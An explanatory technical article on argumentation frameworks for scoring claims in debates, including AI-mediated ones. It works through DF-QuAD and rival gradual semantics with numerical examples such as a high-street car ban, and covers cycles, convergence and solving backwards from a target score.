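# Scoring claims in AI-mediated debate with argumentation frameworks: DF-QuAD and other gradual semantics

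## How a debate becomes a graph of claims, attacks and supports

Computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence, represents a debate as a graph and uses the graph to work out how well each claim holds up. Each node is an argument, meaning a statement that other statements can attack or support, and each arrow is an attack or a support. A gradual semantics is a rule for calculating the numerical strength of each argument from the graph and the arguments' starting scores. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced one such rule, DF-QuAD (Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debate), for charts in IBIS, an older notation for hard decisions. Several recent systems apply DF-QuAD to graphs that a language model has written.

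A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a classifier that takes a sequence of words and assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary. The program generates text by choosing a word, adding it to the sequence and running again.

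### Debates with a language model in them

"AI-mediated debate" covers any debate in which a language model argues, judges or organises. Using models as debaters goes back to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using scientific and technological topics that few laypeople know. Human judges picked the right statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after it. They did not improve when they heard only a single advocate. Results were mixed when weaker models judged.

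What the judge does with an objection seems to matter a good deal. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticise it. Debate helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In the other two the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism when it should have checked it. (Elasky and colleagues keep this apart from methods, also under the name of debate, in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote. Those have no judge, but they too leave a transcript full of arguments.)

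Models can also judge debates between people. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) removed the outcomes from six collections of human debates and asked models to determine whether a reply changed the original poster's view, which side won over more of the audience, or whether a Supreme Court petitioner won.

The best-known system in the organising role is probably the Habermas Machine, which *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes as a simulated election. People write down their opinions, one model drafts candidate group statements, a second predicts how each person would rank them, and the winning statement goes back to the group for criticism. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, but they still had to read, write and come back. *Habermolt*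 (2026) tries to spare people this work by having AI representatives deliberate for them.

A judge can read a transcript and announce a verdict without a graph, and most do, but a graph lets a reader find the statement that moved the verdict and dispute it. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a system built on this idea. Users can lower the starting score of an argument they think the model has overrated, or add a missing objection, and the system recalculates its answer. A graph also prevents an objection from being left out of a summary, since every attack enters the calculation, but it cannot establish whether the objection is true.

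### Attacks alone

The simplest graphs contain only attacks. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments paired with a relation that lists which of them attack which. He deliberately ignored what the arguments state. His definition of acceptability formalizes the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. An argument is *acceptable with respect to* a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks that attacker.

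Take three arguments in a chain.

- a: "The museum is open today."
- b: "Today is Monday, and the museum closes on Mondays."
- c: "Today is a public holiday, and the museum opens on every public holiday."

Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. Write F(S) for the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. The *grounded extension*, the most cautious of Dung's answers to the question of what to accept, is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. For a finite graph one finds it by starting from nothing and applying F until the set stops growing:

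- E₀ = ∅.
- E₁ = F(E₀) = {c}. Nothing attacks c, so c needs no defender. Both a and b have an attacker that the empty set cannot answer.
- E₂ = F(E₁) = {a, c}. The only attacker of a is b, and c attacks b.
- E₃ = F(E₂) = {a, c}. The set has stopped growing.

The grounded extension is {a, c}, so the museum is open. b stays out because c attacks it and nothing attacks c. If somebody then adds d, "The holiday was last Monday", which attacks c, the same procedure gives {d} and then {b, d}, reversing the verdicts on a, b and c.

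Sometimes every argument in a debate is attacked. In an example that Dung took from the literature, "Nixon is a pacifist, since he is a Quaker" and "Nixon is no pacifist, since he is a Republican" attack each other. Neither argument can be accepted at the first step, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defined a less cautious notion, the preferred extension, which is a largest possible set of arguments that contains no internal attack and counterattacks every outside argument that attacks it. The Nixon graph has two of these, one for each side. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (Polberg and Hunter, 2017) describes a common way to record such outcomes by labelling each argument. An argument is *in* if all its attackers are out, *out* if at least one attacker is in, and *undecided* otherwise.

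### Why accepted or rejected is too coarse

Those labels are enough to decide whether to set off for the museum, but they are nearly useless for ranking claims. If a public consultation yields two hundred statements and a hundred and twenty are labelled accepted, the labels don't rank those hundred and twenty. Among rejected claims, one with a single unanswered attacker gets the same label as one with fifteen.

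In the museum chain, both a and c are in, but c has no attackers, while a is in only because c defeats b. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005), in *Graduality in Argumentation*, objected that Dung's approach allows only a binary classification, and argued for values on a scale. One scale they discuss, due to Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter, gives c the value 1, b the value 1/2 and a the value 2/3. On this scale, a still ranks above its attacker b, but below the unattacked c.

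Scoring claims with numbers involves choices that labelling them does not. Suppose one claim has two attackers, one of them rebutted, and another claim has a single unanswered attacker. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex show that there is a principled method for ranking either claim higher. A *local* method uses only the values of the direct attackers and ranks the claim with one attacker higher. A *global* method counts whole lines of attack and defence and ranks the claim with two attackers higher, because that claim has a defence. Gradual semantics of the DF-QuAD type are local.

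Some evidence suggests that people's judgments need a finer scale than accepted, rejected and undecided. Polberg and Hunter showed participants two dialogues in five stages, and asked at each stage how far they agreed with each statement and how they thought the statements were related. Participants used more than three levels of agreement. They also saw positive links between statements that defence, in Dung's sense of attacking an attacker, could not account for. Polberg and Hunter call the study exploratory, and it does not show that any particular formula reproduces the levels people chose. It does suggest that an attack-only graph with three labels is a poor record of how a debate affected its audience. Participants also often disagreed with the intended structure, and with one another, about which statements attacked or supported which, which complicates drawing such graphs.

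### Adding support

"The air gets cleaner", offered as a reason for closing a street to cars, supports a claim but attacks nothing. Dung's framework has arrows only for attacks, so this reason would appear in the graph without an arrow. In 2005 Claudette Cayrol and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex added a second kind of arrow for support. Their paper *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs* (2013) restates the result, a *bipolar argumentation framework*, as a set of arguments with two relations, attack and support.

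Support is harder to define than attack. The 2013 paper compares three readings. On the *deductive* reading, anyone who accepts the supporting claim must also accept its target, the claim it supports. On the *necessary* reading, one cannot accept the target without accepting the supporter. On the *evidential* reading, some arguments stand by themselves and all others need a chain of support leading back to one of those. The choice of reading affects whether an attack on a supporter also counts as an attack on its target. "The electric meter works" is necessary support for "the lamp will light up", so an electrician who finds a fault in the meter has in effect attacked the claim about the lamp as well. "Liverpool wins its last match" supports "Liverpool wins the league" but isn't necessary for it, because Liverpool may also win the league if Manchester slips up. An injury to Liverpool's best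 player therefore attacks the claim about the match but should not count as an attack on the claim about the league.

Gradual semantics mostly avoid the problem by defining a supporter only as something that raises its target's strength and an attacker only as something that lowers it. This suits ordinary debates, where most supports are one reason among several. But when a supporter loses its strength, the target loses only what that supporter added. Someone who wants the broken meter to count against the claim about the lamp therefore has to enter "the meter is broken" as an attack on that claim.

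### Base scores and the QBAF

The remaining ingredient is a starting value. Dung's arguments all begin equal, whereas in a real debate some statements are plausible on their face and others are not. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, gave the general definition that most later work uses. A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, or QBAF, is a quadruple

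⟨X, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩

in which

- X is a finite set of arguments;
- R⁻ ⊆ X × X is the attack relation, where (β, α) ∈ R⁻ means that β attacks α;
- R⁺ ⊆ X × X is the support relation, which shares no pair with R⁻;
- τ : X → [0, 1] gives each argument its *base score*, the strength it has before anyone counts its attackers and supporters.

DF-QuAD uses a scale from 0 to 1, though Baroni and colleagues allow others. The base score may reflect votes, the authority of a source or a language model's estimate. The older frameworks are special cases. The graph reduces to a Dung framework when it has no supports and every base score is the maximum, and to a bipolar framework when every argument has the same base score.

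A gradual semantics is a function σ : X → [0, 1] that gives a *strength* to every argument in a QBAF, including the root claim (the claim the debate is about). Alfano and colleagues read a strength of 0 as total rejection, 1 as total acceptance and the values between as degrees of acceptance. Most gradual semantics work in two steps. An aggregation step combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters, and a combination step adjusts the argument's base score by the result. The aggregation step uses an attacker's strength σ, which already reflects the attacks on it, rather than its base score τ. In a graph without cycles, one can therefore start with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and work towards the root claim. With cycles, the calculation may never converge, so the definition in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) allows a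 strength to be undefined.

Many functions fit this description, including unreasonable ones. Baroni and colleagues collected 29 properties that earlier writers had required of particular semantics and traced them all to two principles. *Balance* requires that an argument keep its base score when its attackers and supporters are equally strong, and that its strength rise above the base score only if its supporters are stronger and fall below it only if its attackers are stronger. *Monotonicity* requires, roughly, that a higher base score, stronger supporters or weaker attackers never make an argument weaker. These principles constrain the direction in which a strength changes but not the amount, so two semantics that satisfy both can give the same claim different strengths.

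### The high street

One invented debate will serve as the running example. A town is considering whether to ban cars from its main shopping street.

| Label | Argument | Place in the graph | Base score τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | The town should close its high street to cars | root claim | 0.5 |
| S1 | The air gets cleaner | supports C | 0.6 |
| S2 | More people visit on foot | supports C | 0.5 |
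| A1 | Shops lose customers who drive | attacks C | 0.8 |
| R1 | Most customers already walk | attacks A1 | 0.5 |

In the definition's notation, X = {C, S1, S2, A1, R1}, R⁻ = {(A1, C), (R1, A1)} and R⁺ = {(S1, C), (S2, C)}. The graph is a tree rooted at C, a shape Dejl and colleagues also use.

Without the supports and base scores, R1, A1 and C form the same chain as in the museum example. The grounded extension would contain C however doubtful R1 was, because in Dung's framework an unanswered rebuttal defeats its target outright. Here the rebuttal R1 has a base score of only 0.5 and the objection A1 has 0.8, so it is far from obvious that R1 should defeat A1.

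Someone else might have drawn the debate differently. S2 could also attack A1, on the ground that new visitors on foot make up for the lost drivers. R1 could support C directly instead of attacking A1. As an attacker of A1, R1 affects C only by weakening that objection, so it can at most cancel A1's effect on C's score. If R1 supported C directly, it would raise C's score even if nobody had mentioned the shops.

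## How DF-QuAD computes the strength of a claim

DF-QuAD grew out of engineering design, where teams have to choose between alternatives and explain the choice to colleagues in other places. In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS) for recording such reasoning. An IBIS chart starts from an issue, such as which foundation to build on. Candidate answers link to the issue, and arguments for and against link to the answers or to one another. Engineers first drew these charts on paper and later in programs such as designVUE, but they still had to work out themselves which answer the arguments in a finished chart favoured.

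Baroni, Romano and colleagues (2015) automated that step with an algorithm called QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate), described in *Automatic evaluation of design alternatives with quantitative argumentation*. It takes a base score between 0 and 1 for every answer and argument, and returns a final score for each. In one case study, a civil engineer reconstructed a real choice of foundation for a multistorey building on a brownfield site. The engineer set the base scores according to the criterion behind each argument, from 0.8 for performance down to 0.1 for construction time, and QuAD scored piles higher than pad and raft foundations.

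QuAD works on QBAFs with two restrictions. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from an argument back to itself. The label "pro" or "con" must also belong to the argument, whereas a QBAF puts it on the arrow, so in QuAD the same argument cannot support one claim and attack another. In the high-street debate, a user would have to enter S2 ("More people visit on foot") twice for it to support the closure and also attack the objection about drivers.

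### QuAD's jump

QuAD first computes two provisional scores for an argument, one from its attackers and one from its supporters, both starting from the base score. Each attacker of strength s multiplies the running score by 1 − s, and each supporter of strength s moves it a fraction s of the way to 1. If the argument has only attackers or only supporters, the matching provisional score is final. If it has both, QuAD averages the two. QuAD treats attackers and supporters of strength 0 as absent.

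QuAD's averaging can make a single objection lower a score sharply. Rago and colleagues illustrate this with a choice about how to control the ventilation of a dining room. The building management system could control it, which saves energy and suits elderly occupants who need simple settings, or the users could, which increases their satisfaction. With only these supporting arguments, QuAD gives building management 0.925 and user control 0.950. Adding the objection that negligent users can cause losses lowers user control to 0.675 under QuAD, but only to 0.850 under DF-QuAD.

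A base score of 0.5 for user control, a supporter of strength 0.9 and an objection of strength 0.2 reproduce all three of its scores.

- Before the objection, both algorithms close nine tenths of the gap between 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.950.
- After it, QuAD gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 from the attacker alone and still 0.950 from the supporter alone. The average is 0.675.
- DF-QuAD subtracts the objection from the support first, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and then closes seven tenths of the gap: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.850.

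As the objection's strength falls towards zero, QuAD's attacker-only score rises towards 0.5 and the average rises towards 0.725. At exactly zero, the score jumps to 0.950. So of the 0.275 that user control lost, 0.225 came from the existence of an objection and only 0.05 from its strength.

Baroni, Romano and colleagues knew about this discontinuity. They suggested that it is peculiar if nobody can name even one weak supporter for a claim, which may justify a drastic penalty, and that a claim without a single objection may deserve a matching reward. They left open whether this suits every context. Rago and colleagues find the drop disproportionate in engineering design but allow that it may be acceptable in e-democracy. The reasoning seems better suited to a public debate, where many people have looked for objections, than to a chart drawn by two engineers, where a missing objection may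 only mean that neither of them has entered one.

The jump doesn't change the decision in this example. Building management stays at 0.925 and wins under both algorithms after the objection is added, by 0.250 with QuAD and by 0.075 with DF-QuAD.

QuAD has a second oddity, which does change the direction of a result. Rago and colleagues give the example of an argument with a base score of 0.2, one attacker of strength 0.4 and one supporter of strength 0.2. QuAD scores it 0.24 and DF-QuAD 0.16. In QuAD, the attacker alone would lower the score to 0.12, the supporter alone would raise it to 0.36, and the average is 0.24. QuAD therefore raises the argument above its base score even though the attack is twice as strong as the support. This happens because, when the base score is low, a supporter can raise it much further than an attacker can lower it. Baroni, Romano and colleagues had already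 observed that when attack and support are equally strong, QuAD returns the base score only if that score is 0.5.

### The formulas

DF-QuAD cures both faults by comparing the two sides before either of them touches the base score. Its aggregation step condenses all the attackers of an argument α into one number, the *attacking force* v⁻, and all its supporters into another, the *supporting force* v⁺:

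v⁻ = 1 − ∏ (1 − σ(β)), multiplying over every β that attacks α

v⁺ = 1 − ∏ (1 − σ(β)), multiplying over every β that supports α

A side with no arguments has force 0. The combination step then adjusts the base score:

σ(α) = τ(α) − τ(α) · (v⁻ − v⁺)  if v⁻ ≥ v⁺

σ(α) = τ(α) + (1 − τ(α)) · (v⁺ − v⁻)  if v⁻ < v⁺

In the first pair of formulas, 1 − σ(β) is how far an argument falls short of full strength. Multiplying these shortfalls gives the shortfall of the whole side, and subtracting the product from 1 gives that side's force. Two supporters of strength 0.5 each have a shortfall of 0.5, so their joint shortfall is 0.25 and their force is 0.75. A third supporter of the same strength would raise the force to 0.875. Each further one would add less than the one before, and the force never exceeds 1. The same calculation gives the probability that at least one of several independent events will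 happen, but DF-QuAD does not require strengths to be probabilities.

*Quantitative Argumentation Debates with Votes for Opinion Polling*, which applies DF-QuAD to opinion polls, restates the aggregation as merging strengths two at a time. Strengths v₁ and v₂ merge into v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂, the result merges with the third argument's strength, and so on. This gives the same number as the product formula.

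The second pair of formulas adjusts the base score, using the difference between the two forces as a fraction. If the attacking force is greater, the argument loses that fraction of its base score. If the supporting force is greater, it gains that fraction of the distance between its base score and 1. If the forces are equal, the argument's strength equals its base score.

The combination step can also be read as a weighted average. If d is the absolute difference between the forces, the strength is (1 − d) × base score + d × target, where the target is 1 if the supporters' force is greater and 0 if the attackers' is. The debate therefore has no effect when d = 0 and fully determines the strength when d = 1. The same difference moves the strength further when the target is further from the base score. For example, if the base score is 0.9, a difference of 0.5 in the supporters' favour raises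 the strength to 0.95, while the same difference in the attackers' favour lowers it to 0.45.

### The high street, from the leaves up

The calculation starts from the leaves, the arguments that nothing attacks or supports. In the high-street debate these are S1 ("The air gets cleaner"), S2 ("More people visit on foot") and R1 ("Most customers already walk"). Their attack and support forces are all 0, so they keep their base scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5.

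Next comes A1, "Shops lose customers who drive", with a base score of 0.8. Its only attacker is R1, so v⁻ = 0.5, and it has no supporters, so v⁺ = 0. The attackers are ahead, and A1 loses half its base score:

σ(A1) = 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Now the root claim C, "The town should close its high street to cars". Its supporters S1 and S2 have shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.5:

v⁺ = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

Its one attacker is A1, which enters with its strength of 0.4 and not its base score of 0.8, so v⁻ = 0.4. The supporters are ahead by 0.4:

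σ(C) = 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7

| Argument | Base score τ | Attacking force v⁻ | Supporting force v⁺ | Strength σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| S2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

R1 has halved the objection about drivers, which it would have defeated outright in Dung's framework.

The two other ways of drawing this debate use the same statements and base scores but give different scores for C. If S2 attacks A1 as well as supporting C, the force against A1 rises to 0.75, A1 falls to 0.2 and C reaches 0.8. If R1 supports C directly instead of attacking A1, the supporting force on C rises to 0.9, but A1 attacks with its full strength of 0.8, and C gets only 0.55.

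Some versions of DF-QuAD also assign weights to attacks and supports. In the version Han and colleagues use, each weight is between 0 and 1, and the algorithm multiplies the attacker's or supporter's strength by it before aggregating. If the council thinks lost trade matters only half as much to the decision as the other points, it can give the arrow from A1 to C a weight of 0.5. The objection then counts as 0.2 instead of 0.4, and C rises to 0.8. If every weight is 1, the formulas are the same as the ordinary ones.

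### What follows from the formulas

The order in which people put forward their arguments doesn't affect the final scores, because a product is the same in any order of multiplication. It does affect the scores along the way. Suppose the high-street debate begins with C alone, at 0.5. S1 raises it to 0.8, A1 lowers it to 0.4, S2 raises it to 0.5, and R1 raises it to 0.7. Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) give names to such histories in *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*. If the threshold for credibility is 0.5, C is *live* because it ends at or above the threshold, but it isn't *safe* because it fell to 0.4 during the debate. Another order of speaking could have made it safe with the same final score. If a town stops the debate early and takes the current score as its answer, that answer therefore depends on the order in which people spoke.

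Adding an attacker never makes its target stronger, and adding a supporter never makes its target weaker. Both results come from the original DF-QuAD paper, and Baroni and colleagues include them in their catalogue. They apply only to the direct target, so an attacker can still strengthen a claim indirectly, as R1 did when it raised C from 0.5 to 0.7 by weakening an attacker of C. The balance principle holds when each side is measured by its force, so two supporters of strength 0.5 each cancel one attacker of strength 0.75.

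**Vanishing arguments.** As the strength of an attacker or supporter approaches 0, the scores approach those of the graph without it. This is the property that gives DF-QuAD its name, and QuAD lacks it. A fuller version of the ventilation chart shows an argument that has almost vanished. In it, Rago and colleagues give every answer and argument a base score of 0.5 and let three objections attack the point about elderly occupants: user controls are relatively simple, occupants who have difficulty will probably have carers, and the building's target market is young professionals. Together the three reduce the point from 0.5 to 0.0625. Building management, which it supports, ends at about 0.766. If one deleted the point and its objections altogether, building management would have 0.75. (QuAD gives the same scores in this chart. Nothing attacks the building-management answer directly, and where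 only one side is present the two algorithms agree.)

**Saturation.** An argument of strength 1 has no shortfall, so it makes the whole product 0 and the force of its side 1, whatever else is on that side. If S1 had a base score of 1, the supporting force on C would be 1 with or without S2, though A1 would still limit C to 0.8. Many middling arguments on one side have nearly the same effect, and this is probably more common. For example, ten supporters of strength 0.5 have a joint force above 0.999. Some rival semantics avoid this ceiling by adding strengths instead of multiplying shortfalls.

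An argument ends with a strength of exactly 1 only if its supporting force is 1 and its attacking force is 0, or if its base score is 1 and its supporting force is at least as great as its attacking force. The conditions for exactly 0 mirror these. In an acyclic graph, therefore, no argument can reach 0 or 1 unless somebody has entered a 0 or a 1 as a base score. Baroni, Romano and colleagues liked this feature in QuAD because it means that certainty enters a debate only when an expert deliberately chooses it.

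**Agreement with Dung.** If an acyclic graph has only attacks and every base score is 1, DF-QuAD gives strength 1 to the members of the grounded extension and 0 to everything else. In the museum chain, c has strength 1, b falls to 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, and a has strength 1 because its only attacker has strength 0. Baroni, Romano and colleagues proved this result for QuAD. It also holds for DF-QuAD because the two algorithms give the same strengths when there are no supporters. The agreement does not hold when base scores are below 1. If every base score in the chain is 0.5, c has strength 0.5, b has 0.25 and a has 0.375.

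### Cycles and running time

In an acyclic graph, DF-QuAD computes every strength in a single pass from the leaves upwards. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, proved that the running time grows linearly with the number of arguments and arrows. An argument that bears on several others needs scoring only once, and the designVUE implementation stores such scores for reuse. The calculation takes negligible time for any debate that people could read.

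A cycle has no first argument to start from. The usual remedy is to give every argument its base score as a provisional strength, then apply the formulas to all of them at once and repeat until the strengths stop changing. They may never stop. For example, the two arguments about Nixon attack each other. If both have a base score of 1, their strengths drop to 0 in the first round, return to 1 in the second, and keep alternating. If both have a base score of 0.5, their strengths converge to 1/3.

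Potyka's results explain the difference. DF-QuAD always converges if all base scores lie strictly between 0 and 1 and each argument has at most one attacker or supporter in total. This is a very small class of debates, and the guarantee cannot be extended much further. One counterexample has only two arguments, with base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. Their strengths are 0.18 and 0.82 after one round, 0.964 and 0.036 after two, and about 0.065 and 0.935 after three, and the swings keep widening towards 0 and 1. Potyka shows that smaller steps can help. If each round moves the strengths only halfway to their new values, the swings shrink and the strengths settle at about 0.643 and 0.357, which satisfy the formulas.

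The same year as DF-QuAD itself, Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, approached cycles differently. They dropped base scores, which many debates lack, and reduced the combination step to a single line:

σ(α) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (v⁺ − v⁻)

This is what DF-QuAD gives when every base score is 0.5. They then read the formulas for a whole graph, cyclic or not, as simultaneous equations whose solution gives the strengths. A fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution. They conjectured that there is only one and left the proof to future work.

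The conjecture is false in general. A counterexample has two camps of ten arguments, with no supports, in which every argument attacks all ten members of the other camp. One solution gives all twenty arguments a strength of about 0.128. Another gives each argument in the first camp about 0.497 and each in the second about 0.0005. These values satisfy the equations, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰ is about 0.497 and 0.5 × (1 − 0.497)¹⁰ is about 0.0005. Swapping the camps gives a third solution. The equations are the same for both camps, so the strengths in such a debate depend on the solver's starting values.

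Most later work avoids all this by requiring acyclic graphs, an assumption that Ganguly and colleagues also make and describe as common. It is a minor restriction when each new statement only replies to earlier ones, because arrows that always point back in time cannot form a loop. It is a more serious one when somebody draws the graph afterwards and finds that two positions attack each other, as in the Nixon case. They then have to remove one of the arrows, and that choice favours one side.

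### Solving backwards

Because DF-QuAD's scores change continuously with its inputs, one can also work backwards from a given score to the input that would produce it. Rago and colleagues ask how strong the objection about negligent users would have to be for the two ventilation answers to tie. Building management scores 0.925. If the objection has strength x, user control scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − x), which equals 0.925 when x = 0.05. An engineer who feels sure that user control is the better answer must therefore hold that the objection deserves less than 0.05. If that seems too low, either the engineer is wrong about user control or an argument is missing from the chart.

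Under QuAD, no strength of objection produces a tie. A tie requires user control to score 0.925, but it scores 0.950 without an objection and below 0.725 with any objection, however weak.

The same calculation can be done one level further down in the high street example. If R1 ("Most customers already walk") has a base score of r, the objection A1 has a strength of 0.8 × (1 − r), and C has a strength of 0.5 + 0.4r. A campaigner who wants C to reach 0.6 needs people to give R1 a base score of 0.25. C can't exceed 0.9 for any value of r, so a campaigner who wants 0.95 must change something else, for example by raising another base score or adding a supporter.

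Adjusting several arguments to achieve a whole ranking requires search rather than algebra by hand. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* covers the general problem. The user chooses which arguments' base scores may change and how certain claims should rank, and the task is to find changes that produce this ranking, preferably with the smallest total adjustment. Sometimes no solution exists. For instance, if none of the adjustable arguments has a path of arrows to the claims in question, changing their base scores cannot affect the ranking. Even when a solution exists, repeatedly adjusting a score in the direction that helps may not find it, because an argument can reach a claim by several paths. A small rise in its base score can then strengthen the claim, while a larger rise weakens it.

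Kampik, Yin, Potyka and Toni, who wrote that paper, tested how often a simple search succeeds with DF-QuAD on random graphs arranged in layers, using a hundred graphs for each of four layouts. When the search could change every base score, it found the wanted ranking in nearly all of them, and the one failure they report disappeared with more iterations. This success rate is less impressive because a solution always exists in this setting. Giving the claims base scores in the desired order and setting every other argument's base score to 0 produces the ranking, but it ignores the debate. When only some of the arguments could change, the search often failed, and it was then unclear whether a solution existed. Other methods seek a target strength for a single claim, and *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) notes that some of them adjust the weights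 on the arrows instead of the base scores.

Rago and colleagues warn that solving backwards is undesirable where manipulation could be a problem. The calculation that helps an engineer find a missing argument also shows an interested party the easiest way to get the result it wants. In the ventilation debate, a supplier of user controls would only need to argue the score of the objection about negligent users down from 0.2 to just under 0.05, rather than refute the objection.

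## Other ways to compute strength, and when they disagree

DF-QuAD scores the high-street closure at 0.70. Other published rules, given the same five arguments and base scores, score it between 0.56 and 0.60. All of them leave the claim above its base score of 0.5, so the choice of rule hardly matters in a debate this small. In larger debates, two reasonable rules can rank the same pair of claims in opposite orders.

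Most of these rules share DF-QuAD's two-step design. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) calls such a rule a *modular semantics*. Designers can replace its aggregation step or its combination step without changing the other. The paper pairs five aggregation steps with five combination steps and proves that all 25 pairings give every argument a strength when the graph is acyclic.

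The design also makes scores easy to check. By contrast, Mossakowski and Neuhaus describe a rule that adds up every path leading to an argument, with longer paths counting for less. In their example, it scores two arguments 2.5 and 3, although both have the same base score and equally strong direct attackers and supporters. Explaining that difference requires tracing the whole graph.

### Adding strengths instead of multiplying shortfalls

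The best-known alternatives to DF-QuAD aggregate by plain addition:

E = (sum of the supporters' strengths) − (sum of the attackers' strengths)

DF-QuAD's aggregate, the supporting force minus the attacking force, always lies between −1 and 1. E has no such limits, so the combination step has to compress it to keep the final strength between 0 and 1. For example, ten supporters of strength 0.5 bring E to 5.

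The *quadratic energy* semantics, which *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2018) presents as a system evolving over time, does this with the function h(x) = x² / (1 + x²):

σ = τ + (1 − τ) · h(E)  if E ≥ 0

σ = τ − τ · h(E)  if E < 0

As in DF-QuAD, the claim moves a fraction of the distance to 1 or to 0. Squaring makes small leads count for very little and large ones for a lot. A lead of 0.1 closes about 1% of the distance, a lead of 1 closes half, and a lead of 3 closes nine tenths. (Anyone implementing the rule should be careful where they copy it from, because Potyka and some later papers misprint the factor 1 − τ as τ.)

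The *Euler-based* semantics uses an exponential:

σ = 1 − (1 − τ²) / (1 + τ · e^E)

*Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2018) uses 2^E where later papers generally use e^E, which makes every change a little smaller than in those papers.

*Interpreting Neural Networks as Gradual Argumentation Frameworks (Including Proof Appendix)* (2020) introduced the *MLP-based* semantics, which treats each argument as an artificial neuron and is named after the multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network. An argument's strength can be computed by converting its base score to odds, τ / (1 − τ), multiplying by e^E, and converting back. A claim with a base score of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, and an attacker of strength 0.5 cuts them to about 2.4 to 1, a strength of 0.71.

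In the high-street debate, R1 ("Most customers already walk") attacks A1 ("Shops lose customers who drive") with strength 0.5. Under quadratic energy, h(0.5) = 0.2, so A1 loses a fifth of its 0.8 and keeps 0.64. DF-QuAD took away half. For the root claim C, E = 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.64 = 0.46 and h(0.46) is about 0.175, which gives C about 0.59. The Euler-based rule leaves A1 at 0.76 and C at 0.56. (With 2 in place of e, C would get 0.54.)

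### The double-ReLU proposal

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, criticize all four rules, mostly using very small graphs in which every base score is 1.

If a single argument attacks a claim, the MLP-based and Euler-based rules leave the claim at 1, because under both rules a claim that starts at 1 always keeps that strength. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0. If two arguments attack the claim and one supports it, DF-QuAD returns 1, because one argument of strength 1 is enough to bring its side's force to the maximum, so the two sides cancel out. Quadratic energy gives 0.5 for one attacker and 0.2 for two, which seems sensible. But it also gives 0.2 for twelve attackers against ten supporters, where the two sides are nearly even. E is −2 there, the same as for two attackers and no supporters.

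The complaint that DF-QuAD lets one attacker reduce a claim to 0 is weaker than the others, because the same behaviour makes DF-QuAD agree with Dung's grounded extension when every base score is 1. Quadratic energy does not agree with it. In the museum chain, it gives the defeated argument b a strength of 0.5 and the reinstated argument a 0.8. Whether an objection that is certain should reduce its target to 0 depends on what the two arguments are about, which a rule that uses only numbers cannot take into account. In Amgoud and Ben-Naim's examples, "Tweety is a penguin" completely defeats "Tweety is a bird, therefore it flies". But if Paula proposes a restaurant because it has the best Mexican food and Paul replies that the food is much better elsewhere, they have a difference of opinion, and there is no reason to reject Paula's argument outright.

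Alfano and colleagues propose to measure the lead against the size of the debate. Write P for the sum of the supporters' strengths and N for the sum of the attackers'. The aggregate is

δ = (P − N) · |P − N| / (P + N)

and the strength is τ + γδ/2, cut off at 0 and 1. (If P and N are both 0, so is δ. A variant divides by the larger of P and N instead of their sum.) The constant γ, here 1, sets how much the debate counts relative to the base score. The name comes from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function common in neural networks that is flat on one side and rises in a straight line on the other. This one is flat at both ends. With twelve attackers against ten supporters, it gives the claim 0.91 instead of 0.2.

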